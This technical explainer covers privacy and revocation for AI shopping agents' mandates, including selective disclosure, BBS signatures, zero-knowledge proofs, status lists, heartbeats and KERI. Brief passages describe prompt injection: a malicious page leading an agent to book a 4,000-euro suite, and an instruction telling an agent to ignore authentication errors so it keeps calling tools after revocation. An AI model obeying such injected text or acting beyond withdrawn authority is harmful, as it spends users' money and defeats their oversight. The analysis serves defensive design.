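The hotel already has Ana's name, so unlinkable signatures would help her mainly at the museum, or at a pharmacy where she collects an order under a number instead of her name.

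### Batches, BBS signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

The simplest remedy is for Ana's bank to issue, say, 50 copies of the credential, each for a single use. Every copy needs its own key and salts, and the bank must round or randomise the dates, since an exact time of issue could identify the batch. The phone has to manage 50 keys and fetch more copies when it runs out. Shops can no longer match the copies, but the bank can still recognise each one if a shop sends it back. Fett and colleagues say that no format based on salted hashes can prevent this, and that a government that issues credentials could order verifiers to report what they see.

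BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, solve this by having the holder compute a new proof for each presentation. The issuer signs all the fields once, and each proof shows that the holder has a valid signature on the revealed fields and on others that stay hidden. The holder never shows the signature, and nobody, not even the issuer, can tell from two proofs that they came from the same credential. BBS is still a draft in the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, where version 10 appeared in January 2026. With the curve the draft recommends, a proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden field, so a proof with ten hidden fields takes 592 bytes.

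That is small enough for any website. But issuers would have to change how they sign, and the secure chips in today's phones don't support the method. BBS also reveals or hides a field as a whole, so the agent would need an additional proof to show that 380 euros is within a hidden limit.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For Ana, the statement could be "I hold a mandate that carries a valid signature, names this hotel, has not expired and has a limit of at least 380 euros." The hotel checks the proof and learns that the statement is true, but not whether the limit is 381 euros or 4,000.

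Google has released a system of this kind for existing identity documents, for instance to prove that someone is over 18 without showing a date of birth, and published the code in July 2025. Frigo and Shelat describe the method in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024). Many digital documents and phones already use ECDSA signatures, so neither the issuer nor the phone's hardware has to change. Their software proves knowledge of one such signature in 60 milliseconds, and a complete proof about an identity document takes 1.2 seconds on a phone. The code wasn't written for mandates, but it supports a document format that AP2 allows for them. Somebody would still have to write and audit the rules for prices, merchants and chains of signatures.

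*AAC Construction Specification* (Hasbini, 2026) proposes a design specifically for agents' mandates. The mandate stays sealed, and its hash goes into a public log. The agent proves that the sealed text matches the hash, covers the proposed action, is in force and breaks none of the user's rules. If other agents passed the authority on, the proof also covers how each step narrowed it. In the worked example, the agent takes about 0.81 seconds to make a proof of roughly 142 kilobytes.

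Hasbini calls these figures illustrative, and they are slightly inconsistent, because the verifier takes about 50 milliseconds to check the proof but 47 to make its whole decision. A method called Groth16 produces much smaller proofs, under 200 bytes, but it needs a separate setup ceremony for each set of rules, and a failed ceremony would let someone forge proofs. Hasbini reasonably avoids it because the rules for mandates are likely to change.

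A bigger problem is that the design hides the contents of the mandate but not whose it is. Every verifier receives the same hash and a reference to the user's public key, so any two can link Ana's purchases. Hasbini checks the user's signature outside the proof because ECDSA is awkward inside one, but this no longer seems a good reason given Frigo and Shelat's 60 milliseconds. The sealed mandate's listed fields also include no salt, so anyone who knew the rest of the text could guess Ana's limit, as with an unsalted SD-JWT. In the worked example, the agent sends the proof with a macaroon that lists the permitted types of action in plain text.

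| Method | Size or time | Who can match two uses | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of SD-JWTs | One ordinary credential per use | The issuer, if shops cooperate | The issuer signs many copies |
| BBS signatures | 272 bytes plus 32 per hidden field | Nobody, from the proofs alone | The issuer's signatures and phone hardware |
| Google's system | 1.2 seconds on a phone | Nobody, from the proofs alone | Wallet and verifier software |
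| Hasbini's design | 0.81 seconds, 142 kilobytes (illustrative) | Every verifier | Software for all parties, and a public log |

For now, batches are the practical choice for a shop or bank that already uses SD-JWT. Google's system gives stronger privacy, and its delay of about a second hardly matters when an agent is waiting instead of a person.

### Recognising only the agent's operator

Before booking, Ana's agent looks at rooms and prices. At that stage the hotel mainly wants to know that the visitor is a reputable shopping agent and not a program that copies its prices or tests stolen cards. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, meets this need by identifying the agent and the company that operates it. The operator registers with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory, and the agent signs its web requests with the matching private key.

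The signatures follow Web Bot Auth, a proposal for identifying automated visitors to websites. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare checks them on behalf of merchants. In their sample request, the signature covers:

- the website's name and the path of the requested page
- the time of signing and an expiry time one hour later
- the identifier of the agent's key and the type of signature
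- a nonce
- a tag, which should tell the merchant whether the agent is browsing or paying.

Cloudflare looks up the key, checks the times and the tag, rejects any nonce it has seen recently and verifies the signature. The sample uses the general tag `web-bot-auth`, but Cloudflare's check expects `agent-browser-auth` or `agent-payer-auth`, so developers need to change the tag before using the sample.

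According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an agent can also tell the merchant what it intends to do and whether the consumer already has an account there, and can optionally send payment data. However, Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* notes that the agent signs the consumer and payment data with the same private key it uses for the web request. The hotel therefore has the operator's assurance that Ana is the customer, but nothing signed by Ana.

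The protocol therefore doesn't prove a mandate. Lohe and Allen present their sample as evidence that the agent may browse for a specific Visa cardholder, but none of its signed fields names a cardholder or contains a spending limit. If a malicious page got Ana's agent to book a suite for 4,000 euros, the agent's signature would still be valid.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature shows the request is "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source". "Unaltered" applies only to what the agent signed. The sample signature covers the page's address but not the body of the request, where a booking form would normally put the dates and the price. The encrypted connection protects the body as it crosses the internet, but not from a faulty or dishonest server that handles it along the way.

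This limited proof is about right for browsing. If an operator uses one key for thousands of customers, the hotel can't tell which of them is looking at its rooms. When the agent wants to book, the hotel should also ask for a mandate. The proof and the mandate are easy to use together. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same kind of signed request, and Mastercard has announced tools for combining it with Verifiable Intent, which adds the user's signature.

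### A different identifier for each company

Sometimes a company has a good reason to recognise a returning customer, for example to credit loyalty points. It can do so with an identifier that stays the same at one company but differs from one company to the next. OpenID Connect has offered such identifiers since 2014, and Datalayer's software for the Personal Agent Protocol does the same. One method in the OpenID Connect standard is

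identifier = SHA-256(company's domain ‖ user's account number ‖ secret salt).

Ana's identity provider computes this for each company. The hotel gets the same value on every visit, and the museum gets one that looks unrelated. If the hash didn't include a secret salt, the hotel could hash every possible account number with the museum's domain and match the results against the museum's values.

The identity provider can still link all of Ana's identifiers. A draft extension to BBS prevents this by having the holder compute the identifier from a secret and prove that it did so correctly. No method can stop the two companies from linking their records if Ana gives both the same email address or card number, and most online shops require an email address or card number.

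### Abuse by agents that nobody can recognise

The main objection to this privacy is that it also protects people who misuse it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns of swarms of cloned agents that evade reputation systems and commit fraud while their owners deny responsibility. Suppose someone reserves every refundable room at a hotel and cancels at the last minute every week. If each booking uses an unlinkable credential and a new name, the hotel can't tell that they all come from one person.

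A per-company identifier answers most of this objection. The hotel can ban the identifier without knowing whose it is, as long as the issuer gives each person only one per company. The ban doesn't stop someone from doing the same thing once at each of a hundred hotels. To catch that, the hotels would have to compare customers or report them to the issuer, and either would reduce privacy. A deposit would be simpler and would also deter people who use their real names.

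Unlinkability also makes it harder to count how often an agent has used a mandate. If Ana's agent shows two hotels unlinkable proofs, a payment provider that sees only the proofs can't tell that both come from the same 400-euro mandate. Cryptographers solve this with a nullifier, a tag that the agent computes from a secret in the mandate. The agent proves that the tag is correct without revealing the secret. The same mandate always produces the same tag, so a second use can be detected, but the tag doesn't identify Ana or link to her other mandates. Both hotels still have to check the tag against the same register.

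### Opening the hidden fields in a dispute

Auditors and courts may later need the fields that the hotel wasn't allowed to see. If Ana says her mandate allowed only refundable rooms, somebody has to produce the full text.

SD-JWT handles this fairly well because the hotel keeps the signed mandate with its hashes, and Ana or her agent can supply the missing disclosures months later. The hashes show whether anyone has changed them. *AAC Selective Disclosure* (2026), an Internet-Draft, uses the same technique for records of what agents did, so a regulator can read every field while an auditing partner sees only the outcome.

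Nobody can confirm the hidden values later unless someone has kept the salts, even if everyone remembers the values. Fett and colleagues recommend that issuers and verifiers store neither the signed data nor the disclosures, to limit the damage from a data breach, but they allow exceptions for legal audits. AP2 has the agent store each mandate with its receipt. The agent's operator may therefore hold the fullest record, but it has little reason to preserve that record if the agent made the mistake.

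The hotel has the checkout mandate, the credential provider has seen the payment mandate with the 400-euro limit, and a shared hash shows that the two belong together. According to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*, Mastercard expects such a trail to settle disputes quickly. That seems optimistic, since Mastercard's draft leaves dispute resolution out of scope and doesn't specify who must reveal what to whom. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hotel has even less, because the proof confirms only the statement that the agent proved at the time. It can't be used to resolve a new question about refunds unless someone has kept the mandate.

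Escrow would make the evidence available without Ana's cooperation. The agent encrypts the hidden fields with an independent body's public key, and the hotel stores the ciphertext, which it can't read. In a dispute, the independent body decrypts the fields and compares them with the hashes in the mandate.

But the hotel can't see whether the sealed package contains the real fields or nonsense. The agent could add a zero-knowledge proof that the contents are genuine, but this takes more computation and more complicated software. The escrow body could instead open every package on arrival, but then it would read everyone's mandates. A thief who obtained the escrow body's private key and the hotels' stored packages could also read them all. Splitting the key among three organisations, any two of which can decrypt together, reduces that risk but makes each dispute slower. Someone must also protect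 the key for years and decide whose court orders to obey.

Escrow is excessive for a 380-euro hotel room. The credential provider could keep the payment mandate until the period for disputing the charge has passed, and a party that refuses to reveal a hidden field could lose the dispute about it. Escrow is easier to justify when an agent signs a lease or a loan, because a dispute may begin years later and the missing field may be worth more than it costs to keep.

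## How to publish that a mandate is withdrawn: status lists and their alternatives

Suppose Ana withdraws her mandate on Wednesday, and on Thursday a copy of her agent that hasn't received the update presents it to a hotel. The signature still verifies and the mandate doesn't expire until Friday, so the hotel will refuse it only if somebody has published the withdrawal where the hotel checks. A hotel chain can cancel its own token in its database, but Ana's agent may present her mandate to hotels that have never dealt with her.

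Anyone who designs a format for such notices has to make six choices:

- The notice can name a token, a mandate, a key or a person. *VERA* (2026), a design for agent workflows that cross company boundaries, requires it to name the single grant that ended.
- The right to sign it may belong to Ana, the issuer of her credential, the agent's operator or several of them.
- It may take effect when Ana asks, when someone publishes it or when the hotel reads it.
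- It may be final, or somebody may be able to reverse it.
- It may reach the hotel within seconds or only at the next daily download.
- If the hotel can't check, it may refuse the booking or accept it anyway.

The last choice looks like a detail, but on the web it undid much of the work that had gone into the others.

### What happened on the web

A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to the site. If a thief copies the site's private key, the authority has to warn every browser.

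Certificate authorities first published certificate revocation lists (CRLs), signed files of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates. These files grow with every revocation, and a browser had to fetch the right one before it could rely on a certificate. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a live query about one certificate. The query is quick when the authority's server is working, but it lets the authority see which sites a person visits.

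The servers that answered revocation queries were sometimes slow or down. Blocking pages for that reason would have annoyed users, so most browsers assumed that a certificate was still valid if no answer came. But a thief with a stolen key usually needs to control the victim's connection to use it, and can then block the query too, so the check failed against the attack it was meant to stop. Chrome stopped making live queries by default in 2012 and relied on a short list of important revocations that Google distributed. In a variant called stapling, the website fetches a recent signed answer and sends it with the certificate. This protects the visitor's privacy, but the answer may be days old.

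CRLite, which researchers proposed in 2017 and Firefox adopted in 2025, compresses all known revocations into a file small enough to send to every browser. It uses Bloom filters, compact tables that match every item they contain but also match some others by accident. The first filter contains the revoked certificates. A second contains the valid certificates that the first matches by accident, a third corrects the second, and so on until no errors remain. This works because public logs list the existing certificates, so whoever builds the filters can find every accidental match in advance. The browser can then check a certificate against its own copy without contacting a server.

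More recently, the industry has turned to shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025, browser makers and certificate authorities voted to cut the maximum in stages, from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and finally to 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large authority that issues free certificates, closed its OCSP service in August 2025 and now also offers certificates that last about six days.

Mandates can follow this example only partly, because web servers renew their certificates automatically, while Ana has to approve each new mandate. But refusing when a check fails is less disruptive with agents than with people, since an agent can try again a minute later, whereas a person who can't open a page gives up or changes browser.

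### Two lists of bits

The IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) gives each credential a numbered position in a long row of bits. The format covers SD-JWT, on which AP2 builds its mandates. Its review record (IETF, 2026) shows that the steering group approved the text on 4 June 2026. It was not yet a published standard in November, when the editors were still preparing revision 21 for publication.

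Suppose Ana's wallet provider runs such a list and assigns her mandate position 70,412. The mandate has to contain this number and the list's web address before anyone signs it, so her wallet must request a position first. When the agent presents the mandate, the hotel proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the mandate's own signature and expiry time. If either fails, it stops without contacting anyone.
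2. It downloads the list from the address in the mandate, or takes a copy it already has.
3. It checks the list's signature and expiry time, and checks that the address written inside the list matches the one in the mandate. Otherwise an attacker could substitute another genuine list, in which position 70,412 belongs to somebody else.
4. It decompresses the list and reads the value at that position.

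A value of 0 means valid, 1 means invalid and 2 means suspended. One bit can hold only 0 or 1, so a publisher that wants to suspend mandates needs two bits for each. The format also allows four or eight bits, for statuses that a particular industry might define.

Suspension creates a privacy problem that revocation mostly avoids. A hotel that keeps a mandate's position in the status list can check it every day and see the mandate change to suspended and back, which suggests that somebody suspected fraud. Looker and colleagues therefore ask publishers to consider revoking a credential and issuing a new one instead of suspending it. This suits an employee badge better than a mandate, because Ana would have to sign the mandate again.

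The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made a similar format, *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a formal Recommendation on 15 May 2025. It treats revocation and suspension as separate purposes, each with its own entry in the credential, so a hotel that reads only the revocation entry would accept a suspended mandate. The standard forbids reversing a revocation, but a publisher could still sign a new list with the bit set back to 0. A verifier that needs to detect such a reversal should keep a record of the revocations it has seen.

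The two formats are similar enough that developers can easily confuse them. In the IETF format, position 0 is the rightmost bit of the first byte, while in the W3C format it is the leftmost. Ana's position, 70,412, is in the byte that covers positions 70,408 to 70,415. Software that reads an IETF list in the W3C order would return the status of mandate 70,411, and every signature would still verify. The IETF format gives the caching time in seconds, and the W3C format gives it in milliseconds. A program that read the W3C's 300,000 milliseconds as seconds would cache the list for about three and a half days instead of five minutes.

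Both formats allow one organisation to issue a credential and another to publish its status. Mandates need this option. In AP2's user credential model, Ana's wallet signs the mandate, but her phone can't serve a list to hotels at all hours, and a list of only her mandates would hide nothing. Her bank or wallet provider could publish a shared list and let her change only her own entries. It would need a way to recognise her without the phone, because she may have lost the phone before cancelling the mandate.

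### A million mandates in 14 kilobytes

With one bit each, a million mandates take 1,000,000 ÷ 8 = 125,000 bytes, or 125 kilobytes. Most of the bits are zero, so the list compresses well. If 1 percent of the mandates are revoked at random, information theory sets this lower limit on the average size:

```
−0.01 × log₂(0.01) − 0.99 × log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits per mandate
0.081 × 1,000,000 ≈ 81,000 bits ≈ 10 kilobytes
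```

A common compression method comes reasonably close. Looker and colleagues give a size of about 14 kilobytes for this case (13.7 KB in their units of 1,024 bytes). The signature and other fields add a little. Listing the 10,000 revoked mandates by 128-bit identifiers, roughly as a CRL would, takes about 161 kilobytes after compression. If people revoked 10 percent of their mandates, the compressed row of bits would still take only about 69 kilobytes.

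The list's size matters because a hotel has to download the whole list again to learn about one change. Downloading a 14-kilobyte list every five minutes adds up to about 4 megabytes a day. A hotel that accepts mandates from 500 publishers would download 2 gigabytes a day, so small publishers would do better to share a list.

### How long a withdrawn mandate still works

The exposure window has three parts. Detection (D) is the time from the theft of a mandate's key until Ana or somebody else asks for revocation. Publication (P) is the time until a new list appears, and caching (C) is the time for which the hotel keeps using its old copy. The window also can't outlast the mandate, so if L is the time left until expiry,

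exposure window ≤ min(L, D + P + C).

If Ana just changes her mind, D is zero. The cases below assume that her wallet provider publishes a new list every 15 minutes. The 12-hour cache time comes from the sample list in the IETF draft.

| Case | Detection | Publication | Caching | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana changes her mind | 0 | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 12 hours 15 minutes |
| Theft, noticed after three hours | 3 hours | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 15 hours 15 minutes |
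| Same theft, shorter cache | 3 hours | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Same theft, one-hour mandate | 3 hours | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 hour |

Shortening the cache from 12 hours to five minutes removes most of the exposure. Going from five minutes to five seconds would remove less than 3 percent of the remaining exposure, because Ana still takes three hours to notice. In the Drift theft, detection likewise took up nearly all of the twelve days or more.

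The publisher sets the caching time in a field called `ttl`. Looker and colleagues recommend that the hotel count this time from the moment of download, which spreads the requests over time. The delay can then reach P + C if the hotel downloads the old list just before the new one appears. If the hotel instead counts from the moment the publisher signed the list, the delay is at most about C, provided that new lists appear at least once every C. When P and C are both 15 minutes, this cuts the worst case from 30 minutes to 15, but all the hotels then request the new list at about the same time.

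These figures assume that nobody interferes. A thief who can block the hotel's connection to the publisher can keep the old list in use until it expires, after which the hotel must not rely on it. Publishers should therefore keep the expiry time short. The IETF draft's sample list is valid for 604,800,000 seconds, or about 19 years, probably because someone entered a week (604,800 seconds) in milliseconds. If a publisher copied that value, a thief who controls the network could keep using a withdrawn mandate until the mandate itself expired.

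Under the draft, the hotel "SHOULD" reject the mandate if it has no usable list, which in IETF language allows exceptions for good reasons. Orie Steele, an IETF reviewer, objected to this wording in January 2026 for positions beyond the end of the list, asking what it could mean to accept a token whose status nobody can state. The draft now requires rejection in that case but still only recommends it when other checks fail. The web's experience supports Steele. If hotels accept mandates whenever a check fails, thieves will deliberately cause failures to get withdrawn mandates accepted.

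### What a status check gives away

If the hotel asked about Ana's mandate by number, the publisher would learn where she plans to stay and when she books. With a shared list, the publisher sees only that the hotel downloaded a list covering a million mandates. The W3C format requires at least 131,072 positions for this reason. Ana's agent can also download the signed list and hand it to the hotel, much as websites do with stapling, so the publisher doesn't learn which hotel it is.

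A dishonest publisher could defeat this by giving each mandate its own list or its own web address. Looker and colleagues note that a verifier can detect this if it sees nearly as many lists as mandates. A booking platform with thousands of customers a day could detect it, but a guest house with two bookings a week probably couldn't.

The position can also be used to track Ana, because it is the same wherever her agent shows the credential. This would undo the privacy that BBS signatures offer, unless the agent hides the position and proves the status in some other way. Single-use copies avoid the problem if each copy has its own position. But if Ana loses her phone and the bank revokes 50 copies at once, anyone who compares the lists before and after can guess that the 50 belong together. The bank could spread the copies over several lists, or revoke them over several hours, which would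 leave some usable for longer.

Ana and the hotel may later disagree about whether her mandate was valid on Thursday at two o'clock. The IETF format has an optional query for the list as it stood at a past time, but Looker and colleagues advise against offering it without a strong reason, because it would let others reconstruct a credential's history. The hotel can instead keep the signed list it relied on, which is only 14 kilobytes and proves what the publisher was stating at the time.

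A cryptographic accumulator hides the position altogether. It condenses the set of valid mandates into one number, and each agent can prove that its own mandate is in the set without showing which one it is. The classic version gives each mandate its own prime number e and uses a large number N, whose factors only the publisher knows. For three mandates and a public starting number g, the published value is

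A = g^(e₁ × e₂ × e₃) mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The agent with the first mandate holds a witness, w = g^(e₂ × e₃) mod N. Raising w to the power e₁ gives A, which shows that e₁ is in the set. To revoke the second mandate, the publisher replaces A with g^(e₁ × e₃) mod N. The holder of e₂ can't compute a witness for the new value without the factors of N. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show that it knows a matching pair of e and w, and that its signed mandate contains this e, without revealing either number.

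The published value stays at a few hundred bytes however many mandates there are, but every revocation changes it and makes every other agent's witness out of date. If people revoke 10,000 of a million mandates in a week, each of the other 990,000 agents has to process 10,000 changes. Agents can do this in batches, but one that has been offline can't prove that its mandate hasn't been revoked until it catches up. According to Looker and colleagues, accumulators still had scalability problems and no standard in 2026. Like BBS signatures, they would help Ana mainly at the museum, because a large shared list protects her nearly as well at the hotel.

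Ana's credential provider handles every payment under the mandate, so a live query from the provider to the list's publisher reveals much less than a query from the hotel would, and nothing if one company plays both roles. For a booking like Ana's, the best arrangement available today is probably for hotels to refresh their copy of the list every few minutes and for the credential provider to query the publisher live before it releases the money.

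### Sending the news instead of waiting for a question

A publisher can also send out revocations as they happen. OpenID's Shared Signals Framework defines how one company sends signed security events, such as the end of a user's session, to others that have subscribed. These events can arrive within seconds. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites a related Internet-Draft, Global Token Revocation, that lets one company ask another to revoke all of a user's tokens at once.

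Ana's publisher can't send an event to every hotel, because it doesn't know which one her agent will approach. In Ganesan's design, the event goes to the agent's side instead. An authenticator, which keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, subscribes to events from the identity provider and destroys the matching keys when a revocation arrives. The agent then can't answer any hotel's nonce, so the hotels don't need to receive the event.

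This works well against a misbehaving language model but less well against an attacker who controls the machine. The attacker could block the event, and the keys would remain. The subscriber also can't tell whether a message was lost or none was sent, unless the sender transmits at regular intervals even when there is nothing to report. Pushed events are therefore best used to shorten the usual delay, with a status list or a short expiry time as a backup.

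### Heartbeats: authority that lapses when the parent goes silent

Regular confirmations that a mandate still holds can also replace revocation notices. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) requires a parent agent to keep confirming that its helpers may continue, and the helpers lose their authority when the confirmations stop. The workstations of the early 1990s renewed their delegations every half hour on the same principle, but Deochake recommends an interval of ten seconds.

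Suppose the travel program is the parent and the room finder its child:

1. Every ten seconds, the travel program signs the number of the current ten-second period. This signed message is the heartbeat.
2. When the room finder contacts the hotel, it signs the hotel's nonce together with the latest heartbeat.
3. The hotel checks both signatures and checks that the room finder's credential names this parent.
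4. It compares the heartbeat's period with its own clock and refuses if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old.

The hotel needs the parent's public key and a clock but no connection to any status service. If Ana shuts down the travel program, the room finder's last heartbeat soon becomes too old. The longest exposure is

maximum age of a heartbeat + interval between heartbeats + clock error,

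or 30 + 10 = 40 seconds with accurate clocks. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. With heartbeats every two seconds and a bound of 8 seconds, he measured 7.8.

He also tested the method with real agents running GPT-4o-mini and a shorter limit of 20 seconds. Five agents were calling tools when he shut down their coordinator. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that, though 48 calls would still be a lot if each one booked a room. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases, so the OAuth agents could have made some 14,000 calls before their tokens expired at the end of the hour.

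In another test, a malicious instruction told an agent to ignore all authentication errors. With only software guardrails around the model, the agent made 20 successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it kept trying, but the verifier refused all ten attempts. The main attraction of heartbeats is that they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Deochake describes the result as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth. The baseline is a token that lasts an hour and that nobody looks up in a database. Against a five-minute token, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

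The drawback is that a verifier cannot tell a lost heartbeat from a revocation. In a simulation where the network dropped 10 percent of heartbeats, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15 percent of legitimate attempts. Sending each heartbeat by two routes cut this to 0.01 percent. Rejecting heartbeats more than 10 seconds old would shorten the time a revoked agent is still accepted, but raise wrongful refusals to 1.11 percent. A slow clock can prolong acceptance, and a verifier whose clock was 30 seconds behind accepted the agent for 70 seconds after the shutdown.

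Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, so the method alone gives no protection against key theft. Somebody then has to tell every verifier to stop trusting that key, which brings back the original problem. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats heartbeats as an efficient way to cut off a whole line of descendant agents, but only where the assumptions about keys and clocks hold.

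Longer chains have a further weakness, because the published procedure has verifiers check only the immediate parent's heartbeat. Suppose the travel program stops, but an attacker controls the room finder, which has its own heartbeat key. The room finder can keep signing heartbeats for the price checker, and a hotel that follows the procedure will accept them. In Deochake's test with 49 agents on four levels, all 48 descendants lost access within 16 seconds of the root's shutdown, but the test did not include a hijacked intermediate agent that kept signing. A careful verifier should ask for a fresh heartbeat from every level.

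Heartbeats suit a company that runs many agents on its own servers, but they are impractical for Ana because her phone would have to sign one every ten seconds until Friday, even when it has no signal. A server at her wallet provider could sign for her, but then she would have to trust the provider to stop when she asks.

### A log of signed withdrawals

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) puts permissions and withdrawals in the same public log. Ana signs a receipt that states what the agent may do and publishes it in the log, which is append-only, so any later change or deletion should be detectable. To withdraw the permission, she signs and publishes a second record that names the receipt. The revocation takes effect at the time of its log entry, and earlier actions remain valid. She can also choose whether it covers the grants that other agents received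 under the receipt.

This record is itself evidence, unlike a bit in a status list. If the operator of Ana's agent denies hearing from her, she can show a signed and dated withdrawal that the operator couldn't have altered.

Verifiers should check the log every 60 seconds, or every 300 seconds for batch work. They may also work offline and skip the revocation check, but the result must then say that revocation was not checked. If Ana has set the field `revocationRequired` to true, an offline verifier must refuse. This lets Ana, who bears the risk, decide what happens when a check is impossible, a choice that neither status list offers. But the field is false by default, so if a user has never heard of it, an offline verifier can still proceed without a check, which is the web's old behaviour. Software should set the field to true for anything that spends money.

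Two of the draft's rules need repair. Under one, verifiers should become more cautious if a revocation record hasn't reached them within 300 seconds of its publication. A verifier that hasn't received the record has no evidence that it exists, so it can't measure the delay. The log would have to publish a signed statement every minute, even when there is nothing new, so that verifiers can detect a missing one.

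The draft is also unclear about who may revoke. One passage lets the user, the agent's operator and, where the operator has designated one, a platform authority revoke. Another mentions only the user, who must sign with the same key that signed the receipt. Under the second rule, if Ana lost her phone, she couldn't revoke anything, but a thief who could use the key on it could. Letting the operator revoke as well is safer, because Ana would lose a hotel room through a wrongful revocation but could lose 400 euros through a missing one. Nelson's text is an individual Internet-Draft, and version 10 expires on 15 December 2026.

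### Why Assay stopped treating a revocation as a mandate

Assay is a project that checks and records the tool calls of AI agents. Its *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (draft version 1.0.5, January 2026) originally had three types of mandate, for browsing, purchases and revocation. Version 1.0.2 removed the revocation type. The stated reason is that mandates authorise, while events record what later happens to those mandates, and that separating the two makes the model simpler.

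A mandate in this format has a scope, may have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses, and can itself be revoked. If a revocation were still a mandate, developers would have to decide whether it could expire and whether its expiry would restore the original permission. They would also have to make sure that no program treated a revocation as permission because it was a mandate with a valid signature.

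A revocation is an event that records the mandate's identifier, the time of revocation, a reason and the person who revoked the mandate. The identifier is a hash of the mandate's content, so the event can't apply to an altered version. Uses of the mandate before the recorded time remain valid.

Assay allows 30 seconds of clock error when it checks whether a mandate has expired, but none when it checks for revocation. According to the specification, a tolerance there would give an agent 30 seconds of authority after someone had deliberately withdrawn it. That is sensible, but a verifier whose clock is 20 seconds slow will still accept the mandate for 20 seconds too long.

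Forged revocations are also a danger, since a hotel could inject them to block bookings at its rivals. By default, *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* therefore requires a signature on any revocation that concerns a purchase. For browsing, it requires only that the revocation come from a source on a trusted list. However, the document's sample configuration sets the signature requirement to `false`, so a developer who copies it loses this protection.

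The specification understates the risk of lost revocations. The verifier looks for a revocation event in its own database and proceeds if it finds none, so if the event never arrived, the verifier treats the mandate as if it had not been revoked.

### The formats side by side

| Format | What it names | Who signs | When it takes effect | Can it be undone? | Usual delay | If the verifier can't check |
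|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | A certificate | The authority or its delegate | With the new list | Only a temporary hold | Hours to days | Browsers mostly accepted |
| OCSP | A certificate | The authority or its delegate | With the next answer | Only a temporary hold | Up to days if cached | Browsers mostly accepted |
| IETF Token Status List | A position in a list | The issuer or a publisher it authorises | With the new list | Suspension can | Publication plus `ttl` | Should refuse |
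| W3C Bitstring Status List | A position in a list | The issuer or another publisher | With the new list | Suspension can, revocation can't | Publication plus `ttl` | Own policy decides |
| Accumulator | A credential, without showing which | The publisher | With the new value | The publisher can add it again | Until the verifier has the new value | Depends on how old a value it accepts |
| Pushed event | A session, key or user | The sender, often an identity provider | On arrival | Depends on the event | Seconds | May not notice a lost event |
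| Heartbeats | A parent with its descendants, or one child | Nobody, since the parent stops signing | When the last heartbeat is too old | Yes, by starting again | Up to 40 seconds | Refuses without a fresh heartbeat |
| Delegation Receipts | A receipt, with or without its descendants | The user and, in one passage, the operator or platform | At the time of the log entry | No | 60 to 300 seconds | Accepts offline unless the receipt forbids it |
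| Assay | A mandate | A trusted source, with a signature for purchases | At the time stated in the event | No procedure for it | Until the event arrives | Accepts if it has no event |

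## Replacing a compromised key when two histories conflict: KERI

Revoking a stolen key does not settle which of its earlier signatures are still valid. Suppose Ana signs her hotel mandate on Monday, a thief copies the private key from her phone on Tuesday, and she notices and revokes the key on Thursday.

If a hotel now rejects every mandate signed with the old key, it also cancels the bookings Ana did order. If it accepts those dated before Thursday, the thief can backdate his to Monday, because the signer chooses the date and the signature verifies whether or not the date is true.

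### Dates that a thief can't choose

With a trusted timestamp, the signer doesn't choose the date. Ana's phone sends the mandate's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the hash and time together. This shows that the mandate existed by that time. On Tuesday the thief can't get a timestamp for Monday unless the service helps him. A public append-only log, like the one in Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol, provides similar evidence, because a mandate added on Tuesday can't appear among Monday's entries.

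Neither helps with mandates that the thief signs between the theft and its discovery. A mandate he signs on Tuesday evening gets a genuine timestamp for that time. Ana has to name a time after which nobody should trust the key, but she probably doesn't know when the theft happened. If she picks Monday morning to be safe, she cancels her own hotel mandate. She could also pick an early time to get out of a booking she regrets.

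Verifiers also need to learn which key replaces the old one. If Ana signs the announcement of her new key with the old key, the thief can use the old key to sign an announcement naming a key of his own.

### A log that commits to the next key

Key Event Receipt Infrastructure, or KERI, solves the replacement problem by having the owner commit to the next key before anything goes wrong. The idea dates from *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019). The current version, 1.1, is Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026), written mainly by Samuel Smith for an industry foundation that develops identity standards. In its simplest form, with one key at a time, it works like this:

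1. Ana's wallet creates two key pairs, K1 and K2. It signs with K1 and keeps the private half of K2 somewhere else.
2. The wallet writes the first event of a log, called the inception event. This contains K1's public key, a hash of K2's public key and a list of witnesses. Ana's identifier is a hash of this event, so nobody can change the event and keep the identifier.
3. To record a mandate, the wallet adds an interaction event that contains the mandate's hash and signs it with K1. This anchors the mandate in the log. Each event after the first also contains the hash of the event before it.
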